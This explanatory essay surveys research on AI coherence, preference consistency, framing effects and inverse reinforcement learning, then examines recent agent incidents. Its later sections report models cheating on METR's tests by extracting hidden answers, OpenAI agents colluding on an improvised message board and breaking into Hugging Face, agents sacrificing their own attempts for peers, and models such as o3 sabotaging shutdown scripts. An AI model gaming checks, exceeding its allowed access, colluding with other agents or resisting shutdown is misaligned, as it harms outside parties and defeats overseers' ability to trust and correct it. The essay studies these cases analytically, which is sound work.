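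The study found that error-incoherence rises on longer tasks. Another commenter called this trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes, but the definition doesn't guarantee a rise. In the same example, the first model would finish a 100-step task 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence would fall from 90% to 37% as the task grew to 1,000 steps.

The more serious dispute is about superintelligence. RobertM points out that an AI with a hidden bad goal might behave well whenever people tested it. Its few errors would then look random, and the goal would not show up in the measurements. A commenter who defended the paper argued that a skilled planner with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so scattered failures are evidence that an AI is not such a planner. Even he thought a well-calibrated summary would describe this as "extremely weak evidence" about much more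 capable AI.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from state to state, and among all possible systems that do this, those that optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare. In response, RobertM quotes an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose answer was that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too. Training produces them anyway because developers aim for them. This seems right, and companies are certainly aiming for systems that complete long tasks.

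In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism. They said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The study didn't look at how many errors models make, or at whether the errors within one attempt fit together. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

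The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the first used "incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues report "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence" in their revised blog post. They still predict in the paper's abstract that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This extrapolates a long way from their evidence, which comes from exam questions, faulty software and a network of 5 million parameters.

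The paper makes one exception. It predicts that if training rewards the wrong thing, that mistake will account for a growing share of the error as models improve, because a better model will more reliably do what training rewarded. The paper suggests that this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

A model whose answers vary may still prefer some outcomes to others on average. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such preferences fit a utility function and found that they fit better in larger models.

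The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one about AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each option.

Then they fitted a formula in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

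P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model picks *x* over *y*, and Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the normal (bell) curve. If the average utilities are equal, the formula gives 50%. If *x*'s average is higher by 1 and the two squared spreads add up to 1, it gives about 84%.

The researchers also counted circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in 25% of threes. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also had more decided preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow, and they called some of the values shocking, including cases where a model valued itself above humans. (Obeying the axioms of choice is no protection against that.)

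A newer study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the exercise with seven models on four topics, including religion and policy. It fitted utilities for each model and used them to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and never less than 88.9%. Size made little difference here. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, while the best of the seven averaged 95.6%.

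Models with such orderly preferences can give inconsistent answers partly because the method averages out the inconsistency. A model that picks the parrot 84% of the time can fit the formula perfectly, yet it will contradict itself about 27% of the time if you ask it the same question twice. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time when the researchers swap the order, so it looks indifferent even though it may not have compared the outcomes.

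Allowing only two answers also hides gaps in preferences. The graduate who can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo would have to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treat decided answers as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. Improving one option slightly would be a better test, like the €1,000 raise that revealed the gap in her preferences.

Forcing a choice is still useful. As *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train models to avoid taking sides, so models often answer open questions evasively, but a choice between two options can reveal a leaning they would otherwise not show.

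It is less clear that these preferences guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities to models' preferences, uses them in experiments on behaviour, and reports a gap between the preferences and the behaviour. Similarly, a person might say she would give anything to live by the sea but never look at a house there. Her answers may be perfectly consistent, but anyone who used them to predict her behaviour would be wrong.

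### When new wording changes the answer

Preferences can be free of circles within each question format and still differ between formats. Someone could rank ten cities on paper and then rank them differently over the phone, without contradicting themselves within either ranking. So a low rate of circular preferences doesn't show that a model has one stable set of values.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who tried to score how closely language models match the values of different cultures. The scores changed a great deal with the format and phrasing of the questions.

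Models are also inconsistent when they put amounts on preferences. If a woman would pay €8 for one mug and €5 for another, she should be willing to pay €3 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts like these and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully produce them.

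This doesn't contradict the earlier results. Choosing the better of two mugs requires only a ranking, and a model can rank items correctly while pricing them inconsistently. The models in this study were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistency may come from those estimates and not from any preferences of their own.

The largest change in answers due to wording appears in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). It gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict and the outcome depends on whether enough people vote the same way. Each model answered 20 times under each of two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other, which stressed cooperation. The size of the shift varied a lot between model families.

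This looks like the health programmes that Kahneman and Tversky described first by lives saved and then by deaths. But the number of people a health programme saves doesn't depend on the description, whereas the best vote may depend on how other people will vote. If everyone reads a text that stresses cooperation, each reader has some reason to expect more cooperation from the rest. A rational agent could therefore respond to the wording. To rule this out, a researcher could tell the models exactly how many others will choose B and see whether the wording still matters.

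*Framing Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which rewording a question without changing its meaning changed models' answers, including on moral dilemmas and high-stakes decisions. Telling a model to ignore the wording, or to reason step by step before answering, has helped only partly or only in particular settings.

### Mistakes that people don't make

People are sensitive to wording too, so language models may have picked up human biases from human writing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested this idea in 2024 by giving seven language models problems that psychologists had used to study human reasoning.

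The models made many mistakes, but often not the ones people make. In the cab problem, for instance, people typically ignore how rare Blue cabs are, while a model might try to use that information but get the arithmetic wrong. The models were also inconsistent and could give a different answer when the researchers repeated a problem.

A psychologist who knows the Linda problem can predict roughly how a new group of people will go wrong. Knowledge of human errors is much less useful for predicting a system whose errors have other causes and may not recur. It can even mislead, because a person who gets a simple multiplication wrong probably can't solve a hard physics problem, but a language model that makes the same mistake may well solve it.

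The models in that study are several generations old, and the famous problems have become a poor test of newer models. Textbooks and websites have explained the Linda problem so often that a model can give the right answer from memory. To test whether it can do the reasoning, a researcher has to change the story and the numbers and ask more than once.

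## Can an agent's goals be inferred when its rationality is unknown?

You can infer an agent's goals from its choices if you know how well it reasons, or infer how well it reasons if you know its goals. Someone who sees a language model make unfamiliar mistakes may not know either its goals or how well it reasons.

The same problem comes up with people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would say she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But her behavior is also consistent with overestimating the work and wanting to finish even later.

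### Assuming that the agent makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Part of the difficulty appears even between friends. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts, and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) Either he has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he had a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently, because his belief about the boat is then true.

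Davidson defended a "principle of charity", under which an interpreter has to treat other people as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. His reason was that if a speaker could be wrong about nearly everything, his words could mean anything, and the interpreter would learn nothing by listening to him.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. This is how an ordinary player predicts that a chess program will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. The method fails when the program has a bug, and then you need to know how the program works. When a bug made Deep Blue play a random rook move, Kasparov's team took the intentional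 stance and credited the machine with a deep plan.

An interpreter has to assume some rationality to get started, but one who assumes too much will never find a mistake in the agent's reasoning. Davidson and Dennett didn't quantify how much to assume, but researchers who want a computer to do the interpreting have to be more exact.

### Working backwards from actions to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each step it might take, and learns a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from an agent's behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that biologists have used it to study animals, and that engineers use it for tasks where a person can show a robot good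 behaviour more easily than define it. Whether the estimated reward is what the person really wanted matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to help her get what she wants, but not if it only has to copy her behaviour.

Every such method needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The simplest is that the agent always does what is best for it. But then a driver who misses his exit must have wanted to miss it. The most popular way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

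P(a) = e^(βU(a)) ÷ Σ e^(βU(b)), summed over all available options b

U(a) is the value of option *a*, including expected future rewards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a woman can walk home by the river, which is worth 3 to her, or along the main road, which is worth 2. With only two options, the formula depends on the difference between them, which is 1:

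- If β = 0, she takes the river path 50% of the time.
- If β = 1, she takes it 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)) = 73% of the time.
- If β = 5, she takes it 99.3% of the time.

If you see her take the river path on 73% of days and want to know how much she prefers it, you can infer from the formula only that β times the difference is about 1. She may have a mild preference (a difference of 1) and choose fairly carefully (β = 1), or have a much stronger preference (a difference of 10) and choose less carefully (β = 0.1). A difference of −1 and a β of −1 would also fit, which would mean that she prefers the main road but tends to choose what she likes less. People who use the model exclude this by assuming that β is positive.

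### Three explanations of one man's lunches

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner *p*, which covers everything that leads from wants to actions, including skill, habit and bias. The planner turns the reward into a policy π:

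p(R) = π

The observer has to work out both *p* and R from π alone. Mindermann and Armstrong generously assume that the observer knows π perfectly, and so already knows what the person would do in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

Take a man who always has soup in the canteen on cold days and salad on warm days. Here are three explanations, with what each implies for a colleague who offers to fetch his lunch on a cold day:

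| Planner | Reward | What to fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for soup on cold days and salad on warm days, 0 for anything else | Soup |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for soup on cold days and salad on warm days, 0 for anything else | Anything but soup |
| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

The minimiser picks the lowest reward available, and −1 is lower than 0, so it chooses the same lunches as the maximiser. A more sensible explanation that also fits might be that the man likes fish best but takes the first decent dish he comes to, and the fish is at the far end of the counter.

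If the man's planner is also unknown, every reward function fits his behaviour. Suppose his only wish is to go hungry. A planner that chooses soup on cold days and salad on warm days, whatever reward it is given, would still produce the behaviour we see. This is a stronger result than the earlier point that any behaviour fits some utility function.

Mindermann and Armstrong also show that, whatever policy a helper follows, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour.

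### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't solve this problem, although scientists use simplicity to choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points on a graph. They measure simplicity as AIXI's prior does, by the length of the shortest program that specifies the explanation.

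Suppose the sensible explanation of the man's lunches, with his love of fish and his laziness, takes 1,000 bits. (The numbers are invented.)

1. Running that program tells us what he would eat in every situation. So a description of his behaviour needs only a little more than 1,000 bits.
2. To get the habit explanation, add an instruction that calls this behaviour a habit and sets all rewards to 0. That might take 20 bits.
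3. To get the maximiser, add an instruction that gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does and has him maximise it. That might take 30 bits.
4. To get the minimiser, reverse the signs in both halves of the maximiser, for a few bits more.

The silly explanations can therefore never be much longer than the sensible one, however neat that is. They could be much shorter, because there may be a brief way to describe what the man eats without separating his tastes from his mistakes.

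We can also reverse both signs in the sensible explanation, so that the man hates fish more than anything, is looking for the worst lunch he can find, and misses the fish because it's at the far end of the counter. This version takes about as many bits to describe as the original, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's wishes from their opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible explanation of a real person is probably much longer than the silly ones. It has to include the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their own minds, so a description of the behaviour doesn't settle the question. They offer this argument as a conjecture, and prove only that the silly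 explanations are among the simplest.

The choice of programming language also matters. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation can be written as a single digit, but they would have to know that explanation first.

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity could serve as one. The result therefore shows that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations aren't enough to infer what another person wants, but it doesn't rule out doing so with further assumptions. It leaves open how much an observer has to assume and how much harm a wrong assumption does.

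### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on twelve simulated agents that moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a smaller reward nearby, and half of them also chose partly at random. A neural network learned how each agent planned and used this to estimate what the squares were worth. The researchers then checked how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on those estimates:

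| What the observer assumed | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent follows the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Its way of planning can be learned, starting from near-optimal | roughly 85% |
| Its way of planning can be learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |

When the network had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, the share fell to about zero, which is the problem Mindermann and Armstrong predicted.

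Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because a neural network only plans approximately. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planning program collected 98% and their network about 87%, and they concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning. Across all twelve agents, the exact program averaged only 72%, because it did terribly with some of the agents that chose partly at random. Exact planning is better when its assumption about the agent is right, but the observer doesn't know whether it is.

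The assumption that people are "close to optimal" is also unreliable because it depends on the comparison, as the forum post *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* points out. Compared with an unlimited intelligence that shared our goals and could work out cures for diseases from physics and a few research articles, people barely differ from agents that act at random. But people can easily walk to a door, whereas an agent acting at random would have at most about one chance in a million of taking the twenty steps needed to reach it.

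### Mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person's preferences are often not the easiest to infer. If the woman who walks home were perfectly rational, she would take the river path every day, and you would learn that she prefers it but not by how much. If you know that she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and you see her take it on 73% of days, you can infer that the difference in value between the two routes is about 1.

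Their most realistic test was a simulated driver that had to change lanes. It had one of four reward settings, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged similarly under all four. When it planned only three steps ahead, it merged normally under some settings but drove off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. An observer who knew that the driver planned three steps ahead inferred its setting about as well as someone who gives the right one a probability of 50%. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer did no better than a random guess among the four settings (25%).

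An observer can infer an agent's goals only if it understands the agent's irrationality. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, when the observer used the Boltzmann model for agents with other biases, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. The researchers used simulations because a real person's true reward function isn't available to check estimates against.

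### How wrong can the assumed model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this question with proofs instead of simulations. If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about the agent's goals. The Boltzmann model is safer, because a wrong β does little harm. An observer who thinks that β is 2 when it is 1 will estimate every difference in value between options at half its size, but will still rank the options correctly.

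Under all of the standard models, the inferred rewards can be wrong if the assumed discount rate is wrong. The discount rate is how much less the agent cares about a reward for each step it has to wait. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that however close the assumed rate is to the true one, the inferred reward function may have almost nothing in common with the real one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong rate would still give roughly the right rewards.

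A small error about how much someone values future money can lead an observer to infer a large objection that doesn't exist. Suppose a woman values a euro next year at 90 cents today. She refuses an offer of €10,000 next year for €9,050 now, because to her it is worth only €9,000. An observer who thinks she values next year's euro at 91 cents will calculate that she turned down a profit of €50, and will infer that something about the deal bothers her by at least that much. If the sums were a thousand times larger, the observer would infer an objection worth at least €50,000. An even smaller error in the rate could have the same effect if the sums were larger still.

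These proofs concern what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. They allow any reward function, including ones in which enormous gains and losses almost cancel out. Each of Chan and colleagues' small test problems had only 64 possible reward functions, which helps explain why a roughly correct model was often good enough. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but the observer then has to be sure that the true one isn't among them.

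### What an AI lets an observer check

Mindermann and Armstrong's paper is about human preferences, but their proof doesn't use any fact about people. The same ambiguity should therefore affect an AI, though this is an inference by symmetry. Their conjecture about the complexity of the sensible explanation relies on evidence about human judgement, so it is less clear that it applies to an AI.

When two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour from an agent, it still matters which is right if part of the agent later changes. For example, a shopping assistant that should buy the cheapest suitable printer might keep buying an expensive one. It may be aiming for a low price but comparing prices badly, or it may be aiming for a high price. If its developer improves its ability to compare prices, it will buy cheaper printers in the first case and more expensive ones in the second.

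The developer can run the assistant a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, which nobody could do with a person. If it buys the expensive printer 990 times, a random slip can't explain that, but a steady bias or a steady preference still could. By repeating the test, she can at best learn everything about how the assistant behaves. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knew that much about an agent and still could not separate its biases from its preferences.

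She can also change one thing at a time, such as the order of the printers. If the assistant then switches to the cheap one, it was probably picking the first in the list. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows the results of all these experiments, so they help only if she also assumes that the assistant plans in the same way when the list changes, as Shah and colleagues assumed about people. That assumption is reasonable for a reordered list, but less so if the assistant can tell that it is in a test.

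In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. Anyone who had watched it only in training would have said it wanted the coin.

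That experiment also shows the limits of training records. Unlike anyone studying a person's upbringing, a developer knows exactly what she rewarded, and so which behaviour the training encouraged. She can also measure how well the program does the training tasks, since their rewards are known. But in the video game, the program was rewarded for reaching the coin and learned something closer to "go right".

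Looking inside the system provides evidence that Mindermann and Armstrong's observer lacked, because two systems can behave identically but compute their behaviour differently. If the assistant's internal states show that it has mixed up the two prices, the developer has found a mistake. She can rule out that mistake if they show that it has the prices right and buys the expensive printer anyway.

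Researchers have done this in simple cases. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It is fair to call this internal representation a belief about the board, because it guided the model's predictions as a belief would.

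Goals are harder to find. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steered a mouse through mazes towards some cheese. They found eleven places in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly control where the mouse went by changing them. But the network also tended to steer the mouse towards the top right corner, where the cheese had been in training, so no single goal explained everything it did.

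Interpreting internal states still takes some charity. Numbers inside a network aren't labelled as beliefs or goals, so a researcher labels them by asking which labels would make the behaviour sensible. Examining internal states also wouldn't show whether a program maximises R or minimises −R, if the two differ only in how somebody writes down the calculation. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the program, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what is good for the program or who planned to copy R into a different one.

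The most direct test on a large language model is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted an automatic scoring system would rate highly, including odd ones such as recipes with chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover this objective. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

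Four teams are a small sample, and the training data contained documents describing the scoring system's quirks, which gave the teams something definite to find. The researchers also knew the goal because they had planted it. When a goal develops by accident in training, there is no known answer to check against, and two teams that disagree about it may each have an explanation that fits the evidence.

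## How have investigators explained strange actions by recent AI agents?

An agent's strange behaviour is easiest to explain when its developers know exactly what they rewarded. The standard example comes from a boat-racing game.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the program to increase its score because they assumed a high score would mean a good race.

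The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. To see how circling could score more than racing, suppose a human racer hits 60 targets in two minutes and the three in the lagoon come back every five seconds. A boat that stays in the lagoon for two minutes then hits 3 × 24 = 72 targets.

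An AI agent in a racing game went in circles instead of finishing the race. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the reward for hitting targets had made this the optimal policy, so the agent was scoring well even though its behavior was absurd for a race. This is a classic case of reward hacking.

The researchers could be confident of this explanation because they had chosen the reward themselves and could check that circling earned more of it. They couldn't be as sure what goal their program had learned, because a program can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for, like the one that ran past the coin. Recent agents' actions are harder to explain because the agents are trained on a huge variety of tasks and then follow written instructions, and no single score covers everything they do.

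### One model with three scores

The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and bases the estimate on how often the model completes each one.

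The hours measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, though it might need only ten minutes for each.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on what it did with the attempts in which the model cheated:

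| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to get information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

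An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose Sol makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If METR discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five attempts.

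Whether a cheating attempt is a failure depends on the goal the observer attributes to the model. Sol failed if its goal was to solve the task as set, but cheating succeeded if its goal was to get a pass. Given the second goal, a model that ignored an easy cheat to struggle for an honest solution would be making a poor choice.

METR's usual rule makes sense for people who want to know how much honest work a model can do, but 11.3 hours may be too low, because an attempt in which Sol cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding those attempts may push the estimate too high, since a model probably cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend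 to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. A future model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

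That argument depends on people acting on what they detect. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Its staff traced the activity to agents in a security test that were using an internal system as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

### Why did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

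Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent has to use one particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

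The agents attacked another company while taking a test, which seems senseless. The early explanation, which appears in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they did this to steal the solutions. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its August technical report, calling the behaviour reward hacking and writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online."

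METR's report, published the same day, gives a different motive. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Their account goes roughly like this:

1. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw that the task required them to use. This was an accident.
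2. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the right flags without solving their tasks.
3. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail anyone who had cheated.
4. They looked for ways to fool this check, and hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

As far as METR understands, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If passing was their objective, the attack was pointless and would have seemed mad to anyone who knew how the scorer worked. But like the woman who trusts the label on the gin bottle, the agents were acting on a false belief for which they had some evidence.

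OpenAI's own figures support the part of METR's explanation about impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard. An agent convinced that its task has no solution has little reason to steal one, so these figures fit METR's explanation better than OpenAI's.

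The direct evidence about motive is weaker. METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of the attackers, all of which joined during the busiest hour. The labelling agents could assign an attacker more than one motive. They recorded 97 attackers as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When they had to name a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 attackers and solutions or records for about 30. If 15 of those 60 should have been labelled as mainly wanting solutions or records, the two motives would be equally common.

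METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. It also warns that the motives are hard to separate, because an agent reading the record of another agent's attempt might be looking for a solution or trying to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did the labelling. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled METR on purpose.

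METR couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI investigated on its own. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the library and received a reward. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the attack itself. It is what one would expect if rewards had taught the model to cheat whenever it got stuck, but it doesn't prove that training caused the attack.

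OpenAI also reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the instructions and software of a public product. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the situation, although a 100-fold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven.

METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their scruples were also oddly selective. While hundreds of other agents were breaking into the company's servers, one on the board vetoed a plan to politely email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this manipulative.

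### Agents that spoiled their own chances

Some agents ruined their own attempts in order to collect information for the others. For an agent that wants to pass its own test, this looks irrational. METR's report and OpenAI's suggest several explanations:

- **They had nothing to lose.** Agents that had already seen the flag believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."
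- **They wanted to help.** Agents often wrote that sharing a discovery would be altruistic, or useful to their "peers".
- **They were following a habit or an order.** OpenAI had trained its models to divide work among several agents with a special tool, and thinks that the habit spread to situations without the tool. METR adds that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

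These explanations could all be true of the same agent. Not every agent made the sacrifice. One thought that its planned experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of spoiling its own result, so it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. A researcher could distinguish the explanations by comparing agents that still had a chance of passing with agents that thought they had none. If only the second group volunteered, altruism would explain little of the behavior.

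Fortune (2026) reports that models in a University of California study acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might even feel "something resembling AI solidarity". Even a model that had only learned to imitate people would probably talk about solidarity.

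### Do models resist being switched off?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. This raised the question of whether they had acquired a survival instinct.

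Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected a duller explanation. The model had been asked to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and nobody had clearly told it which mattered more. They rebuilt the experiment and varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
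|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| It may happen, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing it matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. By that measure, the model in the first row complied in 7% of runs, but in the other 93% it was often trying to save its answers or hand them in early, not sabotage the shutdown.

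A model that valued its own survival should resist more when it learns that it will be wiped, and it should resist even when its work is done. Gemini did neither. When the shutdown came only after the last problem, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even with the original instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearest instructions, in 500 runs each. (No resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and no resistance in 500 with about 0.6%.)

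Palisade Research told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". This reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own.

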